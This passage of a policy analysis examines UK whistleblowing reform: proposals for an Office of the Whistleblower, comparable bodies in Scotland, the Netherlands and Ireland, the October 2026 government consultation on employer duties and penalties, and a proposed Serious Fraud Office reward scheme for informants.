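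The objection is strong against an Office that investigates wrongdoing itself, because it would need to understand fields as different as hospital care and pension funds. It is much weaker against an Office that sets minimum standards, because no existing body does that for regulators as a group. The Office would not need specialist knowledge of each field to require every regulator to acknowledge a report, protect the whistleblower's identity and explain what the regulator can and cannot do.

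A central body might also notice things that separate regulators miss. Baroness Kramer described the Office in a speech as a hub that could spot patterns of wrongdoing, as in the Post Office scandal (Parallel Parliament, *All 9 Baroness Kramer contributions to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, 2025). This would depend on regulators and employers sharing the reports they receive, since most workers report to their employer first.

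Cost is harder to assess because nobody has published an estimate. It would depend mainly on how many cases the Office took on. Regulators received about 49,000 disclosures in 2021–22. If each caseworker could complete 20 reviews a year, the Office would need about 25 caseworkers to review the handling of one disclosure in a hundred, and about 245 to review one in ten. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they show that the same bill could produce either the "compact office" Baroness Kramer described or the body with "significant staffing resources" Lord Callanan described.

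Supporters answer that ignored warnings cost more, and cite Protect's £426 million estimate for three scandals. An Office might pay for itself by preventing a small part of such losses, but nobody knows whether it would. Supporters also say that fines would fund it. WhistleblowersUK compares this with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, but that body says it is funded mainly by fees and passes its fines to the Treasury. An Office that kept its fines would have an uncertain income and a financial reason to impose them. A levy on larger employers would avoid both problems, though employers would no doubt resist it.

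The Labour government has been less dismissive than its predecessor. The journalist David Hencke quotes the minister Baroness Jones telling peers that the government was looking at the "role and remit" of a possible body, and that the body's cost would need examining.

A more serious objection is that an employer may reasonably doubt the impartiality of a body that advises a whistleblower, investigates the report and then decides on compensation. Protect's *Unpacked*, which compared three bills in 2020, warned that combining such functions would create conflicts of interest. WhistleblowersUK wants the Office both to "champion whistleblowing" and to arbitrate between whistleblowers and employers, which would make these conflicts worse.

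The 2022 bill's right of appeal protects an employer that can afford to use it. It does less for a whistleblower whose adviser and judge work for the same organisation. She may worry that what she tells her adviser will reach the judge. Separate departments with a legal barrier between them would help, but the simplest solution is to leave advice to charities and compensation to tribunals.

The next two objections apply only if Parliament repeals PIDA. Over more than 25 years, judges have settled questions such as when a report serves the public interest and whose motives count when an employer dismisses someone. The 2022 bill would replace many of the words those judges interpreted. Lawyers would have to argue some of the questions again, and the uncertainty would fall on early claimants. Baroness Kramer answers that PIDA is "virtually unamendable" because it works only within employment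 law. Parliament has amended it several times, but never to cover the general public, so she has a point about that part of her plan.

Raphael also feared a "black hole" if Parliament abolished workers' rights before the Office opened, though ministers could avoid this by repealing PIDA later.

Delay is a risk even without such a gap. Raphael gives the example of an accountant who rang Protect the day after her dismissal. She had reported people at the top of her company for interfering with the accounts, and already faced a wait of about two years for a tribunal hearing. Raphael asks whether she would have to pause her unfair dismissal claim while the Office, and perhaps a second tribunal, decided whether she had blown the whistle.

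Baroness Kramer says the Office would be far quicker than an employment tribunal and would cost the whistleblower nothing. She is probably right about cases where the employer accepts the Office's decision. But an employer that appealed could force a full hearing, and the whistleblower might then wait longer than under the present system. Raphael wrote when the wait was about two years. Some hearings are now listed for 2029, so an Office that settled even half of its cases within months would look more attractive. Workers who also had claims for unpaid wages or discrimination would still need the employment tribunal.

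### Protect's commissioner

Protect accepts much of the criticism of the present system but proposes a different remedy. Its draft bill, launched in 2019, would create a Whistleblowing Commissioner to set standards for employers and regulators, investigate cases where they had mishandled a concern or mistreated a whistleblower, and fine those that broke the standards. The commissioner would also publish an annual report on breaches. Protect would keep and strengthen PIDA.

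Under Protect's *Reform 2*, employers with 50 or more staff would have to provide a reporting channel, put a senior person in charge, protect confidentiality, prevent victimisation, give feedback and train staff. The care company in the earlier example would therefore break the law if it ignored the accounts clerk's email about false invoices, even if nobody punished her. The commissioner could investigate and fine the company. If the company dismissed her, she would still claim compensation in an employment tribunal, under rules closer to those for discrimination claims.

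| Question | Protect's commissioner | WhistleblowersUK's Office |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it would protect | People who report through work, including volunteers and non-executive directors | Everyone |
| Advice to whistleblowers | Left to others | Provided by the Office |
| Compensation for retaliation | Employment tribunal | The Office, with the tribunal as an alternative in its 2026 account |
| Fines | Yes, preferably linked to turnover | Yes |
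| Criminal offence of retaliation | No | Yes |
| PIDA | Keep and strengthen | Repeal in the published draft |

Protect opposes a general right for the public because customers and relatives do not risk their jobs as workers do and may lack inside knowledge. It would give a separate claim to relatives and others who suffer because of someone else's disclosure. Protect's approach would leave out some people with a real grievance, such as a care home patient's daughter who is banned from visiting after she complains, though other laws may help her.

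On criminal penalties, Protect argues that retaliation is hard to prove beyond reasonable doubt and that the threat of prison would put people off working in whistleblowing teams. It noted in 2020 that Australia had brought no prosecutions under the offences it introduced in 2014. WhistleblowersUK thinks personal liability would deter managers, though an offence is unlikely to deter them for long if prosecutors never use it.

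WhistleblowersUK's own plan is not entirely settled. In *The Whistleblowing Bill*, it promises specialist tribunals with trained judges in place of "ill-equipped employment courts", but in its May 2026 questions and answers, the Office arbitrates and the employment tribunal remains. WhistleblowersUK and Protect are also closer than their drafts suggest, since both signed the September 2025 joint letter *UK whistleblowing law is stuck in 1998*, which asked for an independent commissioner with enforcement powers. Raphael has said Protect does not oppose an Office that sets and enforces standards, provided workers keep their rights. In its 2026 briefing, Protect suggests starting with the civil service and following the model of a statutory commissioner that the Law Commission recommended for concerns about defence and security.

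### Three bodies that already exist

Scotland, the Netherlands and Ireland have each created a public body for whistleblowing, with different powers.

| Body | Opened | What it covers | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent National Whistleblowing Officer, Scotland | April 2021 | The NHS | Set standards, investigate how NHS bodies handled a concern and treated the person, and make recommendations |
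| Whistleblowers Authority (Huis voor Klokkenluiders), Netherlands | July 2016 | Public and private employers | Advise whistleblowers, investigate wrongdoing and retaliation, and make recommendations |
| Protected Disclosures Commissioner, Ireland | January 2023 | Public and private sectors | Pass reports to a suitable body, and follow them up itself as a last resort |

The Scottish body is the closest to Protect's model. The Scottish Public Services Ombudsman, who already handled complaints about public services, took on the role. Under national standards, NHS organisations should deal with simple concerns within five working days and aim to finish investigating others within 20. The standards cover students, volunteers and contractors as well as employees. Someone who is unhappy with the result can go to the Officer, who can demand evidence. The Officer cannot fine an NHS board or award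 compensation, but can report the board to the Scottish Parliament if it rejects a recommendation. Whistleblowers who want compensation still go to an employment tribunal.

This arrangement answers part of the duplication objection, because the Officer reviews how an NHS body dealt with a concern and leaves the running of hospitals to others. Giving the job to an existing ombudsman also avoided setting up a separate organisation. But the Officer deals with one public service whose boards answer to the Scottish government. Private companies have more reason to resist recommendations, so a British body covering all sectors would probably need the power to issue fines, as Protect proposes.

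The Dutch Authority combines more functions, but it struggled at first. The law separates its advisers from its investigators, which meets part of Protect's concern about conflicts of interest. Even so, by the end of 2017, a year and a half after opening, the Authority had not completed any investigations, and its chair stepped down amid internal conflict. It later published investigations, but its findings do not bind employers or settle who is legally liable. The Authority did not immediately gain the power to impose penalties when the Netherlands strengthened its whistleblowing law in 2023.

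Those first 18 months show the risk of abolishing an existing remedy on the day a new body opens. They do not prove that the design was wrong, because many new organisations start slowly.

Ireland gave a smaller role to its Ombudsman, who also serves as Protected Disclosures Commissioner. People who do not know where to report can go to the Commissioner, who finds the right organisation and passes the report on. This deals with the problem Baroness Kramer described in education, without duplicating the work of regulators. Retaliation claims go instead to the Workplace Relations Commission, the Irish body for employment disputes. In December 2022, Baroness Kramer told the Lords that letters from Irish whistleblowers showed that reforming a law like PIDA was not the answer, but the Commissioner did not begin work until the following month.

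These examples show that a public body can set standards, review how others handle reports and direct people to the right regulator while existing tribunals continue to decide compensation. Showing that whistleblowers fare better as a result would also require figures on how many cases each body completes, how long those cases take, what the body spends and what happens to the people who use it.

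The more ambitious parts of the British bills go beyond anything in the three countries. None of the three bodies can order an employer to pay compensation or keep a dismissed worker on the payroll, none is funded by the fines it collects, and none replaced the right to bring a retaliation claim before a court or tribunal. If Parliament wanted to try these powers, it could first create a standards body alongside PIDA, then add the power to order redress once that body had shown it could complete investigations on time.

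## What the government put out to consultation in October 2026

On 12 October 2026, ministers opened a consultation on which parts of the whistleblowing provisions in the *Employment Rights Act 1996* to change. This is a more modest approach than that of the sponsors of the bills to create an Office of the Whistleblower.

Labour came to power in 2024 with a manifesto promise to strengthen protection for whistleblowers. Its first step was to add sexual harassment to the categories of wrongdoing. The charity Protect welcomed this in *Responding to the publication of the government’s Employment Rights Bill* but said it fell short of the promise, because people who receive reports still had no obligation to investigate them. In December 2024 a minister acknowledged that a look at the law was long overdue, according to Irwin Mitchell's *How effective is the law at protecting whistleblowers?* (2025).

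In December 2025 the government put the subject off again. Its Anti-Corruption Strategy left whistleblower protection for consideration in 2027 and postponed a decision on rewards until the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC had finished a review of fraud. The charity Protect responded with *Failure to Back Whistleblowers Undermines New Anti-Corruption Strategy*. The government then announced the consultation on 15 April 2026, according to Parallel Parliament. Ministers have therefore started earlier than the strategy planned, but they do not expect to respond to the consultation until 2027, so any decision may come no sooner than under the original plan.

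Four bodies issued the document: the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, the Attorney General's Office, the Home Office and the Serious Fraud Office. The last three are involved mainly because the consultation also covers rewards for people who report economic crime (see the next section). Osborne Clarke describes the employment proposals as possible reforms with no implementation date.

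| Subject | Present rule | Change under consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Most employers need not have any | A duty on public employers, and on private ones with 50 or more employees |
| Following up a report | No general duty | Reasonable steps to assess the report and decide what to do |
| Penalties | None, as there is no duty to break | Civil penalties |
| Who has protection | Workers, in a broad sense | More groups |
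| Reports to prescribed persons | The worker must reasonably believe the information is substantially true | Remove that condition |
| Reports to trade unions | No separate route | An express route |
| Interim relief | Apply within seven days | Apply within 14 days |
| Public interest test | Applies to every report | Keep it, with clearer guidance |

### A duty to follow up reports

The government is considering two ways to improve how employers handle reports. One is more detailed guidance without legal force. The other is a statutory duty to maintain effective procedures, explain them in a policy and follow up workers' reports. The duty would also apply to charities and other non-profit organisations with 50 or more employees.

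Guidance alone would probably change little. Most of the employers Grant Thornton interviewed did not regularly consult the existing guidance. In their joint letter of September 2025, campaigners asked for a statutory code of practice instead. Tribunals must take account of the statutory code on disciplinary procedures, and can raise or lower an award by up to a quarter if one side unreasonably ignores it. Employers could have a similar financial reason to read a statutory code on whistleblowing.

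The proposed duty to follow up would require an employer to take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to assess a report's merits and decide what to do about it, but not to investigate every report formally. At present, the home-care company in the earlier example can delete the accounts clerk's email without following it up. Under the new duty, someone other than the finance director might compare the invoices in the email with the carers' rotas, which could take an afternoon. The company could stop there if the rotas showed that the visits had taken place; otherwise, it would have to decide what to do next.

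This version of the duty would suit employers that receive many grievances and personnel complaints, since they could assess those quickly and keep formal investigations for other reports. But a careless or dishonest employer could glance at a report, write "no action" and claim to have followed it up. A loosely worded duty would not stop the sham investigations that some whistleblowers described to Grant Thornton.

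Telling the whistleblower what happened would make that harder. Osborne Clarke advises employers to communicate appropriately with people who raise concerns, but does not list feedback among the proposed duties. The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive requires employers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

The duty to investigate that the House of Lords supported in 2025 had the same 50-employee threshold but also covered some smaller companies, including financial firms. Under the new proposal, an investment firm with 20 staff and billions of pounds under management would have no duty unless its regulator's rules already imposed one.

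The threshold would matter in home care too, where many companies are small. If the clerk's employer had 45 employees, she would gain nothing from the new duty. Much would depend on how the law counted staff. A company with 45 employees and 30 agency carers might fall outside the duty, even though it has more people who might see false invoices than a company with 55 employees.

Ireland uses the same threshold. It began with employers of 250 or more and extended the requirement to those with 50 or more on 17 December 2023, according to the Workplace Relations Commission's *New obligations under the Protected Disclosures Amendment Act 2022*. The British government is also considering phasing in the requirement and exempting employers that already follow equivalent rules, as large banks do.

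Loughlin (2026) reported in *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views* that in November 2026 the Irish government was preparing to ask whistleblowers how its law works in practice. British ministers could learn from the answers, especially about whether the duty led employers to deal with reports or only to write policies. But ministers would have to wait for the answers, and the British consultation closes on 8 January.

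The duty might also strengthen workers' legal position. Breach of a legal obligation is already one of the categories of wrongdoing. If employers had to follow up reports, a worker who complained that her employer had ignored one would be reporting such a breach, and her complaint could itself be a protected disclosure if it met the other tests.

It could also produce better evidence. Claimants often lose because they cannot prove why the employer acted. An employer that had to assess each report would have a record of who read it and when. In the clerk's case, that record might show that the finance director knew about her email on the morning he demoted her. An honest employer could also use the record to show that it had taken her concern seriously.

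### Penalties, and who would impose them

The government proposes civil penalties for employers that break any new duty, so managers would not risk prosecution for having a poor procedure. Osborne Clarke's summary does not say how large the penalties would be or, more importantly, who would impose them. Employers could safely ignore a new duty if nobody enforced it.

The summary does not mention an Office of the Whistleblower, a commissioner or any other new central body. Osborne Clarke lists whistleblowing reform among the government's plans for oversight and enforcement, beside a proposed unit to enforce equal pay, but describes no equivalent unit for whistleblowing. The department's own short description of the consultation mentions the framework in the 1996 Act and the Serious Fraud Office's scheme, but no new institution. Supporters of an Office can still propose one as the enforcer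 in their responses.

An existing body, such as the Fair Work Agency, could do the job instead. The government launched the agency on 7 April 2026 to bring together the enforcement of several employment rights, including the minimum wage and holiday pay. It can demand documents, enter business premises and impose penalties of up to 200% of the money an employer owes its workers. Parliament would need another way to calculate penalties in whistleblowing cases, because an employer that ignores a warning about fraud does not owe the worker money on which to base the penalty.

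The agency can also bring tribunal proceedings on a worker's behalf and provide legal assistance. Using those powers for whistleblowers would partly address Baroness Kramer's complaint that they face employers alone, and Parliament would not have to move their cases to a new body. But the agency is still being set up. It has yet to take over minimum wage enforcement from HM Revenue and Customs, and nobody knows when it will. Adding the whistleblowing procedures of tens of thousands of employers to its work would require more staff and different expertise.

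Sector regulators already know the organisations they oversee. The Care Quality Commission could check a care company's whistleblowing procedure during an inspection. Relying on sector regulators would not work in sectors that have no prescribed person of their own. A retailer, for example, could break the duty without any regulator having a clear reason to notice. A regulator that had ignored a report would also be poorly placed to judge employers that did the same.

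Whoever enforced the duty would rely heavily on workers to report breaches, because outsiders can see little when an employer files a warning and does nothing about it. The enforcer would therefore need to be a prescribed person, so that workers were protected when they reported to it, and to keep their names confidential where it could.

The penalties would apply to breaches of the procedural duty, so they would not necessarily punish retaliation. Suppose the care company checked the invoices promptly, thanked the clerk in writing and then sacked her for embarrassing the finance director. It might still have met its duty to follow up her report. She would still have to go to a tribunal, and the company would pay no penalty on top of her compensation unless the law defined an "effective" procedure as one that also prevents victimisation, as Protect's draft bill would.

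### Who would gain protection

The consultation raises the possibility of protecting more groups, though Osborne Clarke does not name them. The obvious candidates are people who have access to information but no protection under current law, including volunteers, non-executive directors, many self-employed people and job applicants outside the NHS.

The Court of Appeal confirmed the gap for applicants in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025). It held that the law did not protect a woman who had applied unsuccessfully for jobs at the council and said it had treated her badly because she alleged wrongdoing. Protect had intervened to argue that all external applicants should have protection, because employers can otherwise blacklist people who have blown the whistle elsewhere and shut them out of their profession.

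Extending the law to applicants would give a whistleblower a remedy against a prospective employer that rejected her for speaking up at her last job. No Office could guarantee that anyone would hire her. She would still have to find out why she was rejected, and an applicant has less access to evidence than an employee. The change would help most where an interviewer had revealed the reason or a former employer had sent a warning by email.

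The right would have a different value for volunteers, who have no wages to lose. A charity shop volunteer who reports a theft and is told not to come back could expect little beyond an award for injury to feelings. Protection might still influence how the charity treated her. It would also end the present situation in which organisations invite reports from volunteers and suppliers whom the law may not protect.

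Ministers could make some of these changes without a new Act. Since 2013 the Act has allowed them to add groups to the whistleblowing definition of "worker" by order, and they used the power in 2015 for student nurses and midwives. They could probably use it for non-executive directors or volunteers if Parliament approved the order. Protecting applicants outside the NHS and creating the new duty on employers would probably need a new Act.

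A separate consultation could also widen protection. Two days after publishing the whistleblowing document, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published *Make Work Pay* (2026), on who counts as a worker for employment rights generally. The government proposes to place less emphasis on "personal service" and to introduce a presumption that people are workers. Both consultations close on 8 January 2027.

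Personal service means that someone has agreed to do the work themselves. A company may argue that a person who is free to send a substitute runs their own business, even if they have never sent one. For example, a bookkeeper might work at a company's office under a contract that lets her send a substitute. If she reports false accounts and the company ends her contract, it may argue that she was never a worker. She could then lose her case before the tribunal considered her report. Under the proposals, that argument would carry less weight, and the company would have to prove that she was not a worker.

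The change would make less difference to people who work away from a company's premises, because whistleblowing law already covers many of them whether or not they must do the work personally. The plumber sent to hotels in the first section is one example. The status reforms would bring general employment law closer to a rule that has applied to whistleblowers since PIDA took effect.

Law360's *UK Seeks To Make Worker Status Harder To Deny* predicts that the reforms will make it harder for companies to argue that their workforce is self-employed, and will encourage group claims against employers in the gig economy. A courier who reported unsafe vehicles could benefit. A consultant with a dozen clients would probably still be self-employed, and a volunteer with no contract would not benefit. The department also proposes protecting the self-employed from blacklisting, but the existing rules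 on blacklists concern trade union membership and activity. Unless the government widened them, they would not help a contractor whom firms avoided because they had blown the whistle.

### Reports to regulators and trade unions

In the consultation, the government considers removing the extra condition that a worker reporting to a prescribed person must reasonably believe the information is substantially true.

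That could help a worker who has seen only part of a problem. For example, the clerk might find three invoices for visits that do not appear on the rota she can open, and know that managers keep another rota she cannot see. She could reasonably believe that the invoices point to fraud without being confident that it happened. She is protected if she tells her finance director, but if she tells a regulator, the company can argue that she did not believe the allegation strongly enough. The present rule therefore makes it safer to tell the finance director, who may be involved, than the regulator, which has the power to obtain the second rota.

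The condition discourages workers from triggering a regulator's inquiry on a hunch, since an inquiry can damage an innocent company's reputation. But regulators can screen the reports they receive, and workers would still need reasonable grounds for believing that their information pointed to wrongdoing. Knowingly false reports would remain unprotected.

Removing the truth condition might not bring many more reports to regulators, because few workers study the legal tests before they report. Its main effect would be in tribunals, where employers would lose a line of argument. Workers could still lose protection by choosing the wrong regulator, since Osborne Clarke mentions no plan to change the rule that they must reasonably believe the matter falls within the regulator's remit. Some workers who choose the wrong regulator may have good reason for their mistake. A rule protecting anyone who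 approached the wrong regulator in good faith would help them more than removing the truth condition.

The proposed route for disclosures to trade unions would fill a smaller gap. At present, telling a union representative about wrongdoing does not in itself give a worker protection. She may be protected if she is getting legal advice, if her employer's procedure names the union as a place to report, or if she meets the strict conditions for wider disclosure. Few workers would know which of these applied when they spoke to their representative.

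An express route for disclosures to a union would let a worker discuss what she had found before deciding where to take it. The union could also raise several members' concerns with the employer together, making it harder to single one of them out. Protection would matter most once the union approached the employer, because an employer is unlikely to punish someone for a conversation it doesn't know about. Ministers would have to decide whether the worker needed to believe the information was substantially true, and whether she would keep her protection if the union passed it to a newspaper.

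The government has separate, longer-term plans to let employees raise collective grievances about conduct at work. It will consult on these plans with the conciliation service Acas. Osborne Clarke warns employers that some of these grievances may also count as whistleblowing. Neither reform would do much for the majority of workers, who have no union.

### Interim relief and the public interest test

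The proposed 14-day limit for applying for interim relief would give the clerk, dismissed on 2 November, until 16 November to apply. The extra week would help her find a lawyer, gather emails and describe each disclosure.

Judges may be less enthusiastic, because tribunals already postpone other hearings to make room for these applications, and a longer deadline would presumably bring in more of them. The extra time might also improve the applications, and let some claimants get advice that they had little chance of succeeding. The government could test this by publishing how many applications tribunals receive and grant before and after the change.

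Agency workers and others who are not employees would still be unable to apply, although they can lose their income just as suddenly.

Ministers are considering clearer guidance on the public interest test but do not propose to remove it. Guidance could help employers recognise that a complaint about one person's pay may also concern many colleagues. It could not bind a tribunal, so a worker who relied on her employer's reading of the test would still bear the risk that the reading was wrong.

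Keeping the test preserves the distinction Parliament made in 2013 between whistleblowing and private contract disputes. The test may matter less once the qualifying period for ordinary unfair dismissal falls in January 2027, because fewer employees will need to present a private dispute as whistleblowing.

### What the proposals would mean for the civil service

The new duty would cover every public employer, including all government departments. Departments already have whistleblowing policies, and the Civil Service Code states that officials have a right and a responsibility to speak up. Requiring departments to write a policy would therefore change little, but the legal duty to follow up reports would be new.

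In 2023 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, examined whistleblowing in the civil service. It urged the government to make officials more aware of how to raise concerns, improve the experience of those who do and learn more from what they report. A statutory duty can encourage these changes but cannot bring them about by itself, because they depend largely on trust and management.

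Oversight is a further problem. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government had assessed the regulatory oversight of whistleblowing complaints in the public sector. The minister, Kate Dearden, began her answer by saying that public sector workers have the same protection from dismissal and mistreatment as other workers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). That protection covers how the official is treated, but it does not provide for anyone to check what the department did with the report.

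The case of Josie Stewart, the Foreign Office official who went to the BBC about the withdrawal from Afghanistan, shows how far the proposals would reach. The tribunal ruled in her favour and accepted that going to the BBC had been reasonable, partly because another official had already made allegations public and ministers were disputing them. The ruling established that civil servants can sometimes be protected when they speak to journalists, but by then she had been out of her job for about three years.

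A duty to follow up would have given her a legal basis to expect the Foreign Office to assess her concerns, but it might not have persuaded her to rely on a department she did not trust to investigate itself. A protected route to her union would have let her take advice without fear, though the union could not have made the department respond. None of the proposals Osborne Clarke describes would have prevented the loss of her security clearance, on which her job depended.

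Penalties would also work differently in government, because a fine on a department moves public money from one account to another, while a fine on a private company comes out of its owners' money. Publishing the breach, or requiring the department's most senior official to explain it to a parliamentary committee, would probably have more effect. This is one reason an independent commissioner with powers to investigate and report makes more sense for the civil service than a penalty scheme alone. Protect has suggested to MPs that they start there.

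The Public Office (Accountability) Bill offered another way to change how officials behave. The government introduced it in September 2025 after a long campaign by families of the 97 people who died in the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, which the police blamed on the fans. As introduced, the bill would place a duty of candour on public authorities and officials dealing with inquiries, make it an offence to seriously mislead the public, and require each authority to adopt a code of ethical conduct. In January 2026 ministers postponed a Commons debate on the bill after a dispute over how the duty would apply to the intelligence services.

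A duty of candour obliges officials to answer an inquiry truthfully, while whistleblowing protection is for the official who sees the problem years earlier, when there is no inquiry and managers would prefer silence. Amending the bill to require independent investigation of officials' concerns would connect the two. The amendment would not cover nurses' private employers, accountants or anyone else outside public office, so it could not replace the wider reforms.

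### Campaigners, unions and employers

The charity Protect has long asked for the duty central to the consultation, and the government has moved a considerable way towards it. The two still differ on Protect's other demands. Protect wants sanctions for employers found to have retaliated, and a duty of care on regulators towards people who give them information at great personal risk. It also wants enforcement bodies to support whistleblowers in employment tribunal claims and in lawsuits that companies bring to silence them. In Osborne Clarke's summary, the proposals cover what employers must do and who may report, but contain nothing equivalent on regulators or on the cost of bringing a claim.

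The summary also includes no change to the "main reason" test for dismissal, which Protect wants to relax. This could matter more to the clerk than anything in the table above. Even if ministers adopted every proposal in the table, she would still lose her whistleblowing claim over the dismissal if her email was only a secondary reason for it.

The new disclosure route would give unions a formal role, but the duty on employers may help their members more. A representative who raises an ignored safety warning could cite a legal requirement to assess it, whereas today she can appeal only to good practice. Unions would have reason to press for a threshold below 50 employees, since small workplaces often have no representative.

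The cost to employers would depend on how much they already do. Osborne Clarke advises them to act before any legislation by checking that their reporting channels work, keeping reports confidential, and training managers to recognise concerns and avoid retaliation. A large company with a hotline and a compliance team might need to change little. A care company with 60 employees and one overworked manager would have to decide who reads the reports, who steps in when a report is about the manager, and how to keep records. Government templates and a delayed start for smaller employers would make this easier, and would leave workers with more protection than an exemption would.

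## Paying people who report economic crime

The October 2026 consultation also covers rewards paid by the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes the most serious fraud and bribery in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. These rewards would be a separate reform from whistleblowing protection. They would pay for information that leads to successful enforcement, whereas compensation makes up for harm that an employer did to a worker.

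The accounts clerk from the earlier sections could win compensation for her dismissal even if nobody proved that the invoices were false. She could earn a reward only if the invoices led to a successful case, whether or not the company had punished her or even employed her. A supplier with the same documents could claim the reward instead. She would probably get no reward, because the SFO is unlikely to be interested in one small care company's false bills.

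England once relied heavily on paid informers. From the Middle Ages, citizens could sue on the Crown's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Parliament abolished these actions in 1951, after they gained a reputation for encouraging extortion, according to *The Inside Track* (Lockhart, 2024), a study by a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a security think tank. The United States still allows them. Between 1986 and 2022, Americans who sued over fraud against their government recovered more than $50 billion for it and received over $7 billion as their share. Most newer schemes leave the authority in charge of the case and pay the informant afterwards, and the Serious Fraud Office's (SFO's) would do the same.

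### How the SFO scheme would work

Nick Ephgrave, who stepped down as the SFO's director earlier in 2026, campaigned for rewards while in office. The barrister Jonathan Fisher KC gave the idea official backing in July, in the second report of his Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, *Fraud in the Digital Age* (2026). One of its 47 recommendations (LSE, *Dr Jonathan Fisher KC*, 2026) was that the government consult on a reward scheme, which it is now doing. Fisher had talked to victims' advocates, businesses and others, and planned to test his proposals on an expert panel (Fisher, *Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences update July 2025*, 2025). His support therefore rests on expert opinion, and the SFO has not yet tried such payments.

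The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade proposes that people could qualify for payment wherever they are and wherever their information came from. For example, if a self-employed consultant in Dubai discovered that a client, a British engineering company, was paying bribes disguised as fees, and she sent the SFO the invoices and emails, her location would not rule her out.

The government is still consulting on who else should be eligible and what information should count. Schemes in the United States and Canada require original information, which must be new to the authority and come from the informant's own knowledge or analysis. The informant must also come forward before investigators ask her. If the SFO adopted similar rules, the consultant could qualify with invoices that it had never seen, but not by forwarding a newspaper article. Her information would also have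 to be significant enough to help the case.

The SFO would then decide whether to investigate. The informant would be paid only if the case succeeded, and Hodge (2026), in *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes*, describes success as a corporate conviction. Ministers will need to define success carefully, because many of the SFO's largest cases end without a conviction. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, a company pays a penalty and accepts conditions, and prosecutors suspend the charges. In 2017, Rolls-Royce agreed to pay £497 million over bribery under one of these agreements. If the scheme covered only convictions, an informant in a case like that would get nothing.

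The size of the reward is also undecided. Fisher thought the SFO "best placed" to settle how to calculate it, according to the Law Gazette. Schemes abroad usually pay a share of the penalty. If the engineering company paid a £20 million penalty, the consultant would receive £2 million to £6 million under the 10% to 30% range used by the US securities regulator, or £1 million to £3 million under Ontario's range of 5% to 15%. On a penalty as large as Rolls-Royce's, even 10% would come to almost £50 million, which explains why ministers are considering a cap. Ontario caps rewards at 5 million Canadian dollars. A low cap would be easier to defend in public, but it might not persuade a senior banker to risk a career's earnings.

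According to *'Moral hazard'* (Ward-Brennan, 2026), the consultation also covers two possible criminal offences, one for making false reports and one for harassing whistleblowers under the scheme. Fisher wanted the first to apply only to people who know their report is false, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. The second would go further than present employment law, under which a whistleblower can sue but the state does not prosecute. But if it covered only people who report under the scheme, it would not protect a nurse who had reported an unsafe ward.

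The next director of the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) will have to make the plans to pay whistleblowers work. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Whistleblower Plan Looms Over Search For Next SFO Chief* expect the plans to influence who is chosen.

### The schemes that already pay

Two British authorities already reward informants. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) has been able to do so since 2005, but it used to pay small sums under unpublished criteria. According to Lockhart, it paid £509,000 in 2022–23. It paid about £1 million the following year, according to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025).

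HMRC introduced a more generous scheme in November 2025. Under HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, an informant may receive 15% to 30% of the tax collected, not counting penalties and interest, if the information leads HMRC to collect at least £1.5 million. Someone whose report just met that threshold could get between £225,000 and £450,000. But payment is at HMRC's discretion and could come years after the report.

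HMRC will not pay anyone who planned and started the evasion, learned of it as a civil servant, or is already required by law to disclose it. It also will not pay anonymous informants. American schemes let people stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, which may matter a great deal to someone who still works for the company they are reporting.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) pays for inside information about cartels, which are secret agreements between competing companies to do things such as fix prices. Freshfields notes that the maximum payment is £250,000. The CMA does not publish how much it has paid.

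The best-known foreign scheme belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It has paid informants since 2011.

| Scheme | What qualifies | Payment | Cap | Can the informant insist on payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFO (proposed) | Information about economic crime that leads to a corporate conviction | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| HMRC | Information that leads to the collection of at least £1.5 million in tax | 15% to 30% of the tax | None | No, HMRC decides |
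| CMA | Inside information about a cartel | A sum set by the CMA | £250,000 | No, the CMA decides |
| SEC | Original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million | 10% to 30% of the money collected | None | She can appeal against a refusal, but not against the percentage |

HMRC's new scheme is the closest British precedent, but ministers will learn little from it before they respond to the consultation in 2027, because few tax investigations that began with a report in 2026 will have finished by then.

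### Do rewards bring in better information?

In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, argued that paying whistleblowers was unlikely to increase the number or quality of reports. Lockhart tested this and their other objections against evidence from the United States and Canada. She reviewed published research, interviewed 39 people in four countries and discussed her findings in seven sessions with British officials, campaigners and whistleblowers. Her interviewees included 12 current or former officials, but only three whistleblowers and four people from the private sector.

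She found clear evidence that rewards increase the number of reports. The SEC received 18,354 tips in its 2023 financial year, but DLA Piper (2025) puts the share of whistleblowers who receive a reward at 0.5%. According to Ashurst's *Research suggests that paying whistleblowers works*, 444 people have received more than $2.2 billion since 2011, an average of about $5 million each. A single award of $279 million accounts for roughly an eighth of that total. Academics cited by Lockhart estimate that about three-quarters of rewards under the American schemes were worth $5 million or less.

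It is harder to establish whether rewards help authorities catch more criminals. The US tax authority has paid informants $1.3 billion since 2007 and recovered over $7 billion, according to Foot Anstey's *Whistleblowing and Tax Compliance*. But investigators might have found some of that money anyway, and the figures exclude the cost of sifting thousands of useless tips. Lockhart acknowledges that research on rewards relies heavily on American data and on experiments. American penalties are much larger than British ones, so a reward set at the same percentage of the penalty would give a British informant less reason to come forward.

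The evidence for paying outsiders is better. Lockhart cites a 2010 study of 216 corporate frauds in the United States, in which no single type of whistleblower detected more than a fifth of the cases. Clients, competitors, journalists and financial analysts all uncovered some. Ontario's regulator found that most of the people it rewarded did not work inside the company. Employment law offers most of these people nothing, no matter how widely ministers define "worker".

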